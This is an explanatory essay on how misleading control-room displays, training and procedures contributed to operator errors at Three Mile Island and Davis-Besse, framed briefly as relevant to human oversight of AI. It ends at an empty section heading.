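# Control-room interfaces and operator error: from nuclear accidents to the human oversight of AI

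## How operators run a reactor through instruments

A control-room interface consists of the indicators, alarms, screens, controls and labels that operators use to learn the state of a plant and act on it. In a nuclear power station, the operators work outside the reactor building and nobody can look into the reactor while it runs, so they rely on sensor readings presented through the interface. If a gauge is misleading, or is placed where nobody reads it, a competent crew can take the wrong action for reasons that seem sound to them. Several accidents grew worse in this way, most famously the one at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Engineers and psychologists have since developed a body of practice for designing control rooms. People who oversee artificial intelligence (AI) systems now face a related problem, because they too judge a machine largely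 by what they see on a screen.

### The machine

Three Mile Island had pressurized-water reactors, which keep their cooling water under enough pressure that it stays liquid far above its ordinary boiling point. The *Reactor Concepts Manual*, a training text of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes two separate circuits of water. In the first, the primary loop, pumps drive water up through the core, where fission in the fuel heats it, and on to the steam generators. Each pump moves about 100,000 gallons (380,000 litres) a minute. In the steam generators, the hot water runs through many tubes and boils the water around them, the feedwater of the second circuit. The steam turns a turbine, a condenser changes it back to water, and pumps return the water to the steam generators. Because the tube walls keep the circuits apart, little or no radioactive material reaches the turbine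 side.

The pressurizer is a tall tank connected to the primary loop by a pipe called the surge line. Water fills the lower part of the tank, and steam fills the upper part and acts as a cushion. When the water in the loop warms, it expands, pushes up into the tank and squeezes the steam, so the pressure rises. Cooling has the opposite effect. Electric heaters in the tank boil a little water to raise the pressure, and a spray of cooler water condenses some of the steam to lower it. If the spray cannot hold the pressure down, the relief valve at the top opens and lets steam out to a collecting tank. It should close again once the pressure has fallen. If it sticks open, operators can stop the flow by closing the block valve, which is in the same pipe as the relief valve.

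Shutting the reactor down stops the chain reaction but not the heat. Fission leaves radioactive fragments in the fuel, and their decay gives off enough heat to damage the fuel if nothing carries it away. A reactor that has shut down therefore still needs feedwater. When the main feedwater pumps stop, auxiliary pumps draw on a storage tank and keep the steam generators supplied, and the steam goes to the condenser or, failing that, into the open air. (Manufacturers use different names for the same equipment. Westinghouse's "auxiliary feedwater" is the "emergency feedwater" of Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the Three Mile Island reactors, and accident reports use both.)

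If the primary loop itself leaks, emergency injection replaces the lost water. The NRC manual lists four injection systems, each for a different pressure range. High-pressure injection is for small leaks, where water escapes while the pressure stays fairly high. *Analysis of TMI-2 Pressurizer Level Indications* (Anderson, 1986) reports that this system at Three Mile Island Unit 2 started automatically when the primary pressure fell below 1,640 pounds per square inch, and that it could deliver 1,000 gallons a minute. The normal top-up flow was 45 to 70 gallons a minute.

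### Saturation and the pressurizer gauge

The boiling point of water depends on pressure. At the normal pressure of the primary loop, about 2,150 pounds per square inch or 15 megapascals, water boils at about 340 °C. Water at its boiling point is at saturation, and cooler water is subcooled. In normal operation, only the pressurizer is at saturation. The rest of the loop is subcooled and holds almost no steam. Water in the loop can reach saturation by heating up or by losing pressure. At half the normal pressure, the boiling point drops to about 290 °C, so water that was liquid can start to boil without getting any hotter.

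Operators used the water level in the pressurizer to judge how much water the whole loop held. This is reasonable while the rest of the loop is full, because losing water anywhere in the loop lowers the level in the pressurizer. At Three Mile Island the crew normally kept the level between 200 and 260 inches, on a gauge that spanned 400, by adding water to the loop or letting it out.

The inference fails once steam forms elsewhere in the loop. Steam takes up several times the room of the water it came from, so it pushes water along the surge line into the pressurizer. The level in the tank can then rise while the total amount of water falls. A relief valve stuck open at the top of the tank makes this worse by drawing water upward. Anderson found that while the valve was open and liquid stood at the mouth of the surge line, the level climbed until the tank was full. When no more liquid was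 available, flow conditions in the surge line kept the tank from draining, so the level stayed the same.

After the accident, some investigators doubted that the gauge was working, because it showed a full tank while the loop below contained large volumes of steam. They suggested that pressure shocks or heat had damaged the gauge, that water had boiled out of its reference columns, or that hydrogen had bubbled out of solution there. Anderson examined these mechanisms and concluded that none could have produced the recorded readings. The gauge had been accurate to within about 4 percent of its range. Experiments on Semiscale, a scaled-down test loop, produced a similar response.

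How the gauge works explains why a correct reading could mislead. A transmitter compares the weight of the fluid in the pressurizer with that of a column of cooler water beside it. Let D be the height of that reference column and ρr its density. The pressurizer holds water of density ρf up to the level L, and steam of density ρg above it. If DP is the measured pressure difference, expressed as a height of cold water of density ρc, then

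ρc·DP = ρr·D − ρf·L − ρg·(D − L),

and solving for the level gives the formula that the plant computer used:

L = [(ρr − ρg)·D − ρc·DP] / (ρf − ρg).

Every term in the calculation describes the tank or its reference column, not the reactor vessel. Inferring from L that the core is under water depends entirely on the assumption that the rest of the loop contains no steam.

Three Mile Island had no instrument that directly measured the water in the reactor vessel. The NRC's *Human Factors* (1979), a staff draft for the official inquiry, traced the reliance on pressurizer level to a misconception shared by operators, the industry and the NRC itself that this level indicated the total volume of water under all accident conditions. Training reinforced it. Instructors and plant documents strongly warned operators against letting the pressurizer fill completely, which would remove the loop's steam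 cushion. An operator who saw a high level therefore had a reason to cut back water injection just when the core might need it most.

A water-level gauge on the reactor vessel would have helped, though operators would have had to interpret its readings carefully. The trade journal Nuclear Engineering International explains that steam gathers first under the vessel's lid, so the level there can drop quickly even when the whole loop has lost only a little water. US emergency procedures later came to rely on several measurements together. NRC staff found that the procedures direct operators to check the vessel level, the margin below boiling and the pressure trend before stopping injection.

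### The control room and the operator's loop

Control rooms of the 1970s were large and full of hardware. At Three Mile Island Unit 2, the consoles formed a U, and a second U of vertical panels stood behind them across an aisle. The consoles held the switches and meters that operators used often or needed for startup and emergencies. The vertical panels held most of the rest: temperature recorders, radiation monitors, seldom-used switches, and the annunciators, which are labelled tiles that light and sound when a reading crosses a limit. The room had over 750 alarms, according to the NRC staff. *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* (Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 1980), a study for the same inquiry, counted 1,900 displays on the vertical panels. A computer typed out alarms at one line every four seconds, so it could report at most fifteen a minute.

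The plant's safety documents called for a room from which one person could supervise the unit during steady operation, with others helping in abnormal conditions. Even routine work involves several systems at once. To start a plant, operators withdraw control rods until the chain reaction sustains itself and raise the power to about 5 percent. They then switch the steam generators from auxiliary to main feedwater while bringing the turbine up to speed, connect the generator to the grid, and increase the load by about 1 percent a minute. *Human Factors Methods for Nuclear Control Room Design* (Seminara, Eckert and colleagues, 1979) lists these steps in parallel columns for reactor, feedwater and turbine, because a step in one often has to wait for a step in another.

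When something goes wrong, operators work in a loop of noticing, diagnosing, acting and checking. Suppose an alarm indicates low water in a steam generator. An operator has to notice it, perhaps among other alarms. The cause could be a stopped pump, a closed valve or a faulty gauge, and each calls for a different response. The operator picks the most likely explanation and acts on it, for example by using a switch to open a valve and admit more water. The operator then checks whether the valve moved and whether water is flowing, since neither can be confirmed from the switch setting. If the water level does not recover, the diagnosis was probably wrong and the loop starts again. The plant responds slowly, so a crew may have to wait before it can tell whether an action has failed or has not yet had time to work.

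Each step passes through the interface, but diagnosis also depends on other things. The NRC draft lists the aids an operator has in an emergency: written procedures, training in similar situations, and knowledge of the plant and its present condition. Malone and colleagues called diagnosis the essential operator skill and simulation the most effective way to teach it. Simulators took up only 5 percent of training time at Three Mile Island. A misdiagnosis does more harm than a single slip of the hand because the crew interprets later indications based on a wrong belief about what is happening in the plant.

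### Human-factors engineering before 1979

Human-factors engineering is the practice of designing equipment, information and procedures to fit what people can perceive, remember and do. Malone and colleagues said its objective was to prevent human error, and they included staff selection and training in the field. In the United States the field began during the Second World War, when the armed forces found that people misused new machines, or could not get the full benefit from them, because designers had not considered the users' characteristics. The earliest research matched displays and controls to the senses and movements of the people who used them. A panel of the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, cites high-performance aircraft that pilots could not fly safely until designers rebuilt the cockpits around the pilots' capabilities. The panel criticised the field's early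 work for considering only how people and machines interact, because fatigue, management and regulation also affect how well a crew performs.

According to the *Survey of control-room design practices with respect to human factors engineering* (1980), most military and space projects had applied such methods for some thirty years by the 1970s, but designers of nuclear control rooms generally had not. The gap had drawn some attention by about 1975, when an internal NRC memorandum mentioned a contract, worth about $100,000 a year, for the Aerospace Corporation to study control-room displays and operator performance at about five plants.

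The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research body of the US electric utilities, commissioned the fullest examination before the accident. A human-factors team from the aerospace company Lockheed spent eighteen months studying five working control rooms and their training simulators, and reported its findings in November 1976 in *Human factors review of nuclear power plant control room design*. The team held structured interviews with operators and trainers, and watched operators at work in the plants and on the simulators. It assessed the rooms with checklists it had drawn from military and aerospace standards, analyzed representative emergency tasks step by step, evaluated the written procedures, and examined past errors for causes in the design.

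According to a later summary by Seminara and colleagues, four of the five rooms seriously violated standards for human body size, with some displays beyond the limits of viewing and some controls out of reach. The boards were generally too big, and their layout did not follow the functions of the plant. In places one person had to work a control while a second read its display. Operators had to leave their posts to use instruments on racks behind the main boards. Where two reactors shared a control room, some designers had made one board the mirror image of the other, so operators who moved between them had to reverse their habits.

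Seminara, Pack and colleagues gave more detail from these reviews in *Human Factors Engineering Enhancement of Nuclear Power-Plant Control Rooms* (1980). Operators had to search for one switch among rows of identical ones. Some chart recorders built for 24 signals carried twice that number, and a recorder could take four minutes to return to the same signal, long enough for irreversible damage to the equipment it monitored. Some operators had painted troublesome handles different colours or fitted knobs of another shape, usually after a mishap exposed the fault.

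These findings are mostly departures from standards written for other industries. They identify features likely to cause errors but do not measure how many errors each one caused. However, operators' complaints, their improvised repairs and the record of past mistakes agreed with the checklists, so it is hard to attribute the findings to overly strict standards.

The team recommended detailed human-factors standards for control rooms. *Human factors in the nuclear control room*, an article on the study published in the journal *Nuclear Safety* in late 1977, repeated the recommendation and also called for design guides for both existing and new rooms. EPRI paid for a second study, in which the same group showed how to design a panel from the operator's tasks. For each task they listed the decisions and actions required, the plant processes under way, and the quantities to watch with their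 limits, then worked out which displays and controls the board needed. Their report appeared in June 1979, three months after the accident, and still found an urgent need for a design guide. By 1980 about 70 nuclear plants were operating in the United States, and designers had already completed or begun the control boards for an even larger number of others. Each plant was expected to run for 40 years, so any new standard would reach most of these control rooms only as a change to existing boards.

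## Three Mile Island: what the operators saw and what they concluded

The accident at Three Mile Island began with a fault in the equipment that cleans the feedwater. Kemeny (1979) called the fault "extremely small and unimportant" in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*. John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, chaired the twelve-member commission that President Carter appointed two weeks after the accident.

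On 28 March 1979, Unit 2 was running at 97 percent power while workers tried to clear a blocked pipe at one of the polishers, the machines that remove dissolved minerals from the feedwater. Water had probably leaked into the compressed-air system that operates the polishers' valves, as it had at least twice before. The valves shut, and 36 seconds after 4:00 a.m. the feedwater pumps began to stop.

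Four men had to deal with what followed: William Zewe, the shift supervisor; Fred Scheimann, the shift foreman; and Edward Frederick and Craig Faust, the two control-room operators. All four worked for Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran the plant, and held NRC licences. Their later testimony is the main source for what they believed at each moment. The evidence for the plant's actual state is better, partly by luck. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, Babcock & Wilcox had installed a special data recorder for the plant's start-up and never removed it. The NRC did not require plants to have one.

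### The first 150 minutes

At first the safety equipment worked as designed. The turbine shut down, and three emergency feedwater pumps started. With less heat leaving through the steam generators, the primary loop warmed and its pressure rose. The relief valve opened at 2,255 pounds per square inch, and the reactor shut down eight seconds after the first pump stopped. The relief valve should have closed five seconds later, when the pressure had fallen to 2,205, but it stayed open.

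| Time from the start | In the plant | On the panels | What the crew believed and did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 seconds | The relief valve stays open | The valve's light goes out | The valve has closed |
| 14 seconds | Emergency feedwater pumps run, but two shut valves block the water | The pumps show as running; two lights show shut valves | The steam generators are getting water |
| 2 to 4½ minutes | The loop leaks; emergency injection starts | Pressure falls while the pressurizer level rises | There is too much water; Frederick stops one injection pump and throttles the other |
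| 5½ minutes | Water in the loop starts to boil | The level keeps rising | The loop is nearly full; the crew drains water from it |
| 8 minutes | The steam generators have boiled dry | Two lights still show shut valves | Faust finds the shut valves and opens them |
| 10 to 39 minutes | Water from the relief valve overflows its tank | A sump alarm sounds; temperature and pressure rise in the containment building | The water's origin is unknown; the crew stops the sump pumps |
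| 73 to 100 minutes | The main coolant pumps are moving steam along with water | The pumps vibrate severely | The pumps may break; the crew shuts down two, then the other two |
| 142 minutes | The top of the core is out of the water | Radiation alarms have sounded | The crew closes the block valve |

In the first 100 minutes the loop lost about 32,000 gallons (120,000 litres) of coolant, more than a third of its capacity. The Kemeny Commission estimated that the cladding, the metal tubing that holds the fuel, failed in about 90 percent of the fuel rods. Almost all the radioactive iodine stayed inside the plant. The Commission expected the accident to cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the owners could repair the reactor, and more if they could not.

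### The closed feedwater valves

The operators' first mistake involved the emergency feedwater. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator saw that the pumps were running. He did not notice the two lights showing that the valve on each line from the pumps to the steam generators was shut. These valves, which the crew called "twelve-valves", should have been open except during one particular test. The steam generators boiled dry in less than two minutes.

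Nobody has established why the valves were shut. Workers had closed them two days earlier to test the pumps and may never have reopened them. If the valves were reopened, somebody may later have closed them by mistake from a control point elsewhere in the plant, or the operators may have done so in the first moments of the accident.

Accounts of the lights also vary. Operators testified to the Kemeny Commission that a maintenance tag hanging on the panel had obscured one of them. In some later retellings, tags hid both. The Commission found no explanation for why nobody saw the second light. It did find that shift changes at the plant included no systematic check of which valves were open, so the crew coming on duty had no routine that would have caught the error.

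NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days after the accident, listed the closed valves first among six human, design and mechanical failures. Later analysis found that eight minutes without emergency feedwater had no significant effect on the outcome. The closed valves did distract the crew, though. After Faust opened them, the operators had corrected one real fault but still could not make sense of the pressure and level.

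### The light for the relief valve

The crew believed that the relief valve had closed because a light on the panel had gone out. Electric power opens the valve, and the valve should close when the power goes off. The light depended on the same power, so it showed the command sent to the valve. The panel had no position signal from the valve itself. The Kemeny Commission describes the light as showing that a signal to close had gone to the valve. More exactly, a dark light meant that there was no longer a signal to open.

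The Kemeny Commission found that the plant had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year before the accident. The Commission gives no date, but an NRC record of accident precursors (events that could have led to severe core damage) describes a stuck-open relief valve at Unit 2 on 29 March 1978, when the reactor had barely begun operating. The record gives the cause as a blown fuse and a faulty control module in an inverter, part of the plant's vital 120-volt power supply.

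This cause suggests why the new light could have seemed adequate. If an electrical fault had opened the valve in 1978, a light wired to the valve's power would have alerted the crew to a repeat of that fault. But it could not show that the valve had stayed open after its power went off.

According to the Commission, relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and the company had neither told its customers nor stressed the failures in its training. Metropolitan Edison did not class the valve as "safety-related", so its quality assurance programme did not cover it. The operators relied on an indirect indicator for a component that failed fairly often, and nobody had told them how often it failed.

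### Level up, pressure down

Once the crew had accepted that the relief valve was closed, they had to explain why the pressure kept falling while the pressurizer level rose. They trusted the level, which rose for several reasons in the first six minutes. The earliest reason was consistent with what they believed.

Thirteen seconds into the accident, the operators started a pump to add water because the water in the loop was shrinking as it cooled. By 48 seconds, more water was entering the loop than was leaving through the relief valve, and the level in the pressurizer began to rise. At that point, the rising level correctly indicated that the loop was gaining water. Then the steam generators boiled dry, and the water in the loop warmed and expanded, pushing the level higher. About two minutes in, emergency injection started automatically and added 1,000 gallons a minute. At five and a half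 minutes, the water reached saturation, and steam forming in the loop pushed more water into the pressurizer. The operators could not tell from the gauge that the cause of the rise had changed.

About a minute before the boiling started, Frederick had stopped one of the two injection pumps and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He later told the Commission that the rapid rise had led him to believe the injection was excessive and that "we were soon going to have a solid system". In a solid system, water fills even the pressurizer. Instructors had warned against this because it makes pressure hard to control and may damage the equipment. Because the crew believed the system was overfilling, they also drained water from the loop through the let-down line, the pipe that removes surplus coolant in normal operation.

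The loop lost 32,000 gallons in 100 minutes, an average of 320 gallons a minute, including what the crew drained off deliberately. Full injection would have supplied about three times that amount, while the throttled flow supplied less than a third of it. The comparison is approximate because the loop would also have leaked faster at higher pressure. It is consistent with the Kemeny Commission's finding that unthrottled injection would have prevented core damage even with the relief valve stuck open.

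The operators' training had given them no experience of what they were seeing. According to Devanney's blog essay *A Little Background*, which draws on the official inquiries, instructors taught operators to expect pressure and level to move in the same direction. The training simulator always behaved that way. If a trainee let the pressurizer fill completely, the simulator stopped, so nobody could practise what to do next. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, who reached the control room at about 4:45 a.m., later said he had never seen the level go off the top of its range while the pressure was low.

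The Kemeny Commission found that operators knew of saturation in general but had no specific training in its dangers for the core. The panels displayed the coolant's temperature and pressure but, as the Commission pointed out, nothing showed directly that the two together meant the water was turning to steam. Operators would have had to combine the readings themselves, and would first have needed a reason to suspect boiling.

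Another crew had already made the same mistake. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with emergency injection, apparently because they relied on the level. They closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor had been at only 9 percent power, and the Kemeny Commission reports no serious consequences. The similar reaction of a different crew is strong evidence against blaming the individuals on shift at Three Mile Island.

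### Other signs of the leak

Operators could have detected the open valve from several other instruments. The most direct measured the temperature of the pipe between the valve and the drain tank, which collects whatever the valve releases. Under one emergency procedure, 200 °F (93 °C) in this pipe indicated an open valve. Another required operators to close the block valve at 130 °F (54 °C). Zewe recalled a reading of about 230 °F during the accident, and recorded temperatures reached 285 °F (141 °C).

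Zewe had two reasons for discounting the high pipe temperature. First, the relief valve or a neighbouring valve had been leaking slightly, so the pipe was normally hot. He remembered earlier readings just over 200 °F, and the logs he reviewed after the accident showed about 198 °F. Second, he knew that the relief valve had opened at the start, and he expected the pipe to take time to cool. Both explanations were reasonable, but the second became less plausible the longer the pipe stayed hot.

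Management shared the responsibility for this. The Kemeny Commission found that the pipe had been well above 130 °F for weeks and that the block valve had stayed open all that time, against the company's procedure. Because the pipe exceeded the 130 °F limit every day, the limit could no longer serve as a warning. Operators also had too little information about how hot the pipe should get after the relief valve opened normally, so they could not easily tell whether 230 °F meant a brief opening or a continuing leak.

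The drain tank's gauges would have helped the operators tell a small leak from a large one. A small leak warms the tank slowly, but on 28 March the pressure in the tank rose until a safety disc burst at 4:15 a.m. and released water onto the floor of the containment building. The gauges were behind the main consoles, where the crew could not see them from where they worked. The Kemeny Commission lists the placement of key indicators on the back of the panel among the control room's faults.

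The crew received other evidence piece by piece. An alarm at 4:11 a.m. signalled high water in the sump, the low point of the containment building where leaked water gathers. Frederick then took a call from the auxiliary building, where an instrument showed more than six feet of water in the sump, and he confirmed the figure on the control-room computer. He did not know where the water came from and worried that it might be radioactive, so he recommended stopping the pumps that were sending it out of the containment building. The precaution was sensible, but it left the source of the water unexplained. When temperature and pressure rose in the containment building, the crew turned on the coolers and fans, again without establishing the cause. Around 4:20 a.m. instruments also counted more neutrons than normal from the core because steam was displacing water there, but nobody recognised what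 the change meant.

More than 100 alarms went off within minutes, and the Kemeny Commission found that the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Craig Faust, one of the operators, told the Commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. The alarm printer ran more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed, and several instruments went off scale. The crew therefore had to find the few useful readings among many others while believing they knew the valve was shut.

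### The pumps and the discovery

Shortly after 5:00 a.m. the four main coolant pumps began to shake violently because they were pumping steam as well as water. The crew feared the vibration would break the pumps or the pipes. Following their training, they shut down two pumps at 5:14 and the remaining two 27 minutes later.

The operators had shut off the reactor coolant pumps to protect them, which stopped the forced flow of coolant through the core. A reactor can cool itself without pumps through natural circulation, in which warm water rises from the core to the steam generators and cooler water sinks back, but steam in the loop can block that flow. The pumps had kept a mixture of steam and water moving past the fuel. When they stopped, the steam and water could separate. The water level later fell below the top of the core, and the exposed fuel grew so hot that its zirconium cladding reacted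 with steam and produced hydrogen. By about 6:00 a.m., radiation alarms indicated that some of the cladding had ruptured.

The operators closed the block valve at 6:22 a.m., although some chronologies put this a few minutes earlier. It is not certain who prompted them to do so. Leland Rogers, the Babcock & Wilcox representative at the site, testified that he had asked during a telephone conference whether the valve was shut, that Kunder had sent someone to check, and that the answer soon came back that it was. Frederick credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift, but also testified that he and his colleagues had closed the valve because they could think of nothing else to try.

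According to the first two accounts, someone who had not spent two hours with the crew's explanation asked a simple question that the crew had stopped asking. Frederick's second account involves no diagnosis. Closing the valve clearly did not correct the crew's belief about the water. The leak stopped and the pressure began to rise, but the crew took almost another hour to restart high-pressure injection, and then ran it at full flow for only 18 minutes.

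### The Essex study

The NRC set up its own special inquiry alongside the presidential one and hired the Essex Corporation, a human-factors firm, to examine the control room. For this study, Malone and colleagues built a full-scale mock-up of the room from photographs of its panels and had members of the crew walk through the accident in front of it. A walk-through shows where each person stood, what he could see from there and how far he had to go for another reading. Plant records do not contain these details, and people may misremember them in an interview.

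The method has limits. Photographs do not change as the plant changes, so a mock-up cannot reproduce the time pressure or the order in which alarms arrived. The operators also knew by then that the valve had been open, which may have affected what they remembered noticing.

The team followed four sequences of error: the closed feedwater valves, the open relief valve, the throttled injection and the late shutdown of the main coolant pumps. It examined what the operators needed to know at each stage, and whether the equipment, procedures and training had provided it. The relief-valve light and the hidden drain-tank gauges were equipment failures, and the team found many more faults in displays and labels in its wider survey of the room. For the injection and the pumps, the written procedures were just as important. In its staff draft on human factors, the NRC (1979) quoted Essex's remark that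 plant procedures "have not progressed out of the stone age". It noted that the procedures at Three Mile Island gave no guidance on overriding injection that had started automatically, on when to stop the pumps if temperature and level were high and pressure was low, or on when and how to establish natural circulation.

Malone and colleagues attributed the errors to the design of the equipment, the way it presented information, the emergency procedures and the training, not to deficiencies in the operators.

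The evidence supports the main part of this conclusion. The four men held licences and did what their instructors had taught them, and the Davis-Besse operators had reacted in the same way. It is less certain how much the interface was to blame. A study of one accident can show that a panel fault was present when an operator went wrong and could have misled him, but not what the same crew would have done with a better panel and the same training. Training seems the stronger cause of the throttled injection, because the gauge was accurate and in plain view.

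### The verdict of the President's Commission

The Kemeny Commission had a wider remit than Essex, covering the companies, the regulator and the emergency response as well as the control room. Its conclusion sounds harsher towards the crew because it named inappropriate operator action as the major factor that turned a minor incident into a serious accident. It listed control-room design as one contributor to that action, along with deficient training, unclear procedures and organisations' failure to learn from earlier incidents.

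However, the Commission did not accept "operator error" as a sufficient explanation. It agreed with other investigators that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left emergency cooling on, but added that this did not address the fundamental causes. It blamed the utility, the equipment suppliers and the NRC for the shortcomings behind the operators' actions, and considered an accident of this kind eventually inevitable. Physics Today's headline, *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*, used the Commission's phrase for the main cause, which readers could easily take to mean the four men on shift.

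The Kemeny Commission's best evidence was a series of warnings that never reached the operators. Thirteen months before the accident, after Davis-Besse, a senior Babcock & Wilcox engineer urged his company to give operators clear instructions about emergency injection, but no new instructions followed. In January 1978, an NRC official warned that operators were likely to make such an error. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, another utility, analysed the combination of rising level and falling pressure, and Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to answer him. The Commission found that none of these analyses had led to a notice to the utilities before the accident.

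Known problems with the control room had also gone uncorrected. Burns and Roe, the firm that designed the plant, had recognised at the design stage the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it. The firm also never systematically evaluated how well the room would serve in a serious accident. A Unit 2 operator complained to his superiors about the room after an incident in April 1978, but the utility took no corrective action. The Commission thought the room might be adequate for normal operation but found it seriously deficient in an accident. Some members favoured complete modernisation, and all agreed that a few fairly inexpensive improvements could have made the accident much easier to manage.

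The two studies disagree more about what counts as a cause than about what happened. The Commission treated the throttling of the injection as the decisive event and the deficiencies as the reason it happened. Essex treated the throttling as a product of those deficiencies and attributed nothing further to the operators. The studies also weighted the causes differently. Essex put the equipment and its displays first, whereas the Commission began with training and came to the control room last, as a further example of inattention to human factors. The two reports could support different priorities for reform, and a dispute over policy did follow.

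### Would a correct light have been enough?

The strongest reason for thinking so is the time available. The first evidence of ruptured cladding came about two hours after the valve stuck. If a light had shown the valve's true position, someone would have had more than an hour and a half to notice it before the last main pumps stopped. The remedy was simple, since the crew could close the block valve from the control room. The control room at Beznau, a Swiss plant, had an indicator of the relief valve's mechanical position, and by one account its operators recognised a stuck-open valve in about three minutes. This single case at a different type of plant shows what was possible, but not how the Three Mile Island crew would have behaved.

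There are also reasons to doubt that a correct light would have helped. The operators missed at least one correct, unobscured light, the one for the second feedwater valve, for eight minutes. They also explained away a hot drain pipe that their procedures treated as a sign of an open valve. The Kemeny Commission found that the emergency procedure for a stuck-open relief valve did not state that the loop would keep losing coolant until someone closed the block valve. A crew that saw the light and consulted the procedure might therefore have acted without urgency. Even so, a light showing "open" would have been much harder to explain away than a pipe that was always warm, because the light would have directly contradicted the crew's main assumption.

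The Babcock & Wilcox engineer who warned about Davis-Besse thought that the same event at full power would quite possibly, perhaps probably, have uncovered the core, even though the operators there closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. The crew at Three Mile Island had somewhat more time to respond. Even with the valve open and the injection throttled, the core escaped serious damage for as long as the main pumps kept running.

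A correct light would therefore probably have prevented this accident, if somebody had noticed it within the first hour or so. It would not have changed what the operators believed about the pressurizer level. If steam had escaped from the top of the pressurizer by another route, the level would again have risen while the pressure fell, and the crew would have had the same reason to cut the injection. Better training on that point, or a display showing that the coolant was boiling, could have prevented the damage even with the misleading light, because the injection system could have replaced the lost water if the operators had left it running.

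## Other reactor accidents: how far the interface explains them

At Three Mile Island, a single correct light would probably have prevented the damage. Investigators have found faulty displays in other reactor accidents, but a bad interface does not always decide the outcome. To judge how much it mattered, they can ask whether the plant measured the information the crew needed, whether the interface showed it correctly where the crew could use it, and whether a correct reading would have led to a different action in time. Investigators can usually establish what a plant measured and displayed from drawings, records and surviving instruments. They have to judge what the crew would have done with a better display, which depends on how the crew understood the reading and which equipment still worked.

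### Davis-Besse, 1977

The event most like Three Mile Island happened at Davis-Besse in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open and the operators interfered with emergency injection. The plant had instruments for pressure and level, but no direct indicator of flow through the relief valve. The owner, Toledo Edison, installed one only after 1979.

The Davis-Besse crew recovered partly because they closed the block valve about two hours sooner than the crew at Three Mile Island. Low power also helped, because decay heat depends on a reactor's power level and how long it has been running. A reactor shut down from 9 percent power gives off roughly a tenth as much decay heat as one shut down from 97 percent. Davis-Besse had first started up only that year, which reduced the heat further. The recovery is therefore poor evidence that its operators had better displays. A position signal from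 the valve would probably have shortened the leak, though the leak did no serious harm.

The Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned his company about this event, but according to the Kemeny Commission, the department that dealt with customers held back his proposed instruction because it feared that continued injection might fill the pressurizer completely. The operators at Three Mile Island later had the same fear.

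A gap in the safety analysis also made the warning easy to neglect. Rosztoczy (2019), in *Root causes of the Three Mile Island accident*, explains that designers calculated the effects of leaks ranging from a break in the largest pipe to an opening of about 0.1 square foot. The effects became milder as the openings got smaller, and the calculations were expensive, so the designers assumed that the trend continued below that size. The opening of the relief valve was about 2 square inches, a seventh of the smallest opening they had analysed. Nobody had analysed a leak of that size, or any leak at the top of the pressurizer.

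Training staff therefore had no predicted behaviour to teach, and nobody programmed the event into the simulator. The other two American designers of pressurized-water reactors had left out the same analysis. NRC reviewers seldom asked an applicant for more than they had asked of earlier ones, so the omission passed from one plant to the next. Rosztoczy spent his career in safety analysis and may give it too much weight, but his account explains why several separate warnings had so little effect.

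### Davis-Besse, 1985: the wrong buttons

Eight years later the same plant lost all feedwater for nearly twelve minutes, and this time a panel's layout contributed directly to an operator's mistake. The NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) reconstructs the event from interviews and automatic records. At 1:35 a.m. on 9 June 1985, with the reactor at 90 percent power, one of the two main feedwater pumps ran too fast and stopped. A later paper, *Root cause analysis of the June 9, 1985, Davis-Besse event*, traces the start of the trouble to a failed capacitor. The reactor shut down after 30 seconds. Then the valves in both main steam lines closed, cutting off the steam that drove the second pump.

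The operators checked the annunciators to find out why the steam valves had closed, but the relevant tiles were dark. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 85-50* (1985), Toledo Edison believed that a pressure wave had disturbed the instruments measuring water level in the steam generators. A false low-level signal had closed the valves and cleared itself within about three seconds.

Steam generators of this design can boil dry in as little as five minutes, so the crew needed auxiliary feedwater quickly. An automatic protection system was supposed to start it when the water in the generators ran low. If steam pressure fell instead, as it would after a pipe break, the same system shut off the water to the damaged generator. Operators could trigger either response by hand, and their training encouraged them to do so when they saw an automatic action was imminent.

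The buttons were in two columns of five. At 1:41:08 an operator meant to press the fourth pair, for low water level, but pressed the top pair, for low steam pressure. The system responded as if both steam generators had broken pipes and closed the valves that would have let auxiliary feedwater in. Four seconds before the mistake, it had reacted correctly to low water in one generator, and five seconds after the mistake, it detected low water in the other. The low-pressure command had priority and overrode both. If the operator had not pressed any buttons, the system would have ordered feedwater to both generators within seconds.

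NRC investigators found several faults in the panel. The buttons were small, at about knee height, and on a back panel that operators could reach only by walking round the main console. Each label named a plant condition, such as low steam pressure, instead of what the button would do. To isolate a single damaged generator, an operator had to press two buttons on a diagonal. If a button had been labelled as starting the auxiliary feedwater, he would not have had to work out which plant condition matched his purpose.

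Toledo Edison had told the NRC in January that the buttons were among the main items needing improvement, and had recognised that a slip could block the feedwater. It planned to change them by late 1986. Under one layout it was considering, the same slip would have isolated only one generator. The operator had never used the buttons before, and the simulator he trained on did not include the system.

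The shift supervisor corrected the mistake in about a minute. By then both auxiliary pumps had shut down because their turbines ran too fast, and the two closed valves failed to reopen. The NRC team concluded that the slip would have had no significant consequences if the equipment had worked. This slightly understates the slip's effect, because the valves would not have needed to reopen if the operator had not closed them. But the pump failures would have stopped the feedwater even with the valves open, so better buttons might not have prevented the loss of feedwater.

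The staff restored the water by working outside the control room. Equipment operators ran down three levels to the locked pump rooms, where two of them could not restart the turbines until a more experienced colleague arrived with a valve wrench. The assistant shift supervisor prepared a separate start-up pump in about four minutes, which had taken other operators 15 to 20 minutes. Water from this pump reached a steam generator at 1:51:30.

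### The missing display and the ignored monitor

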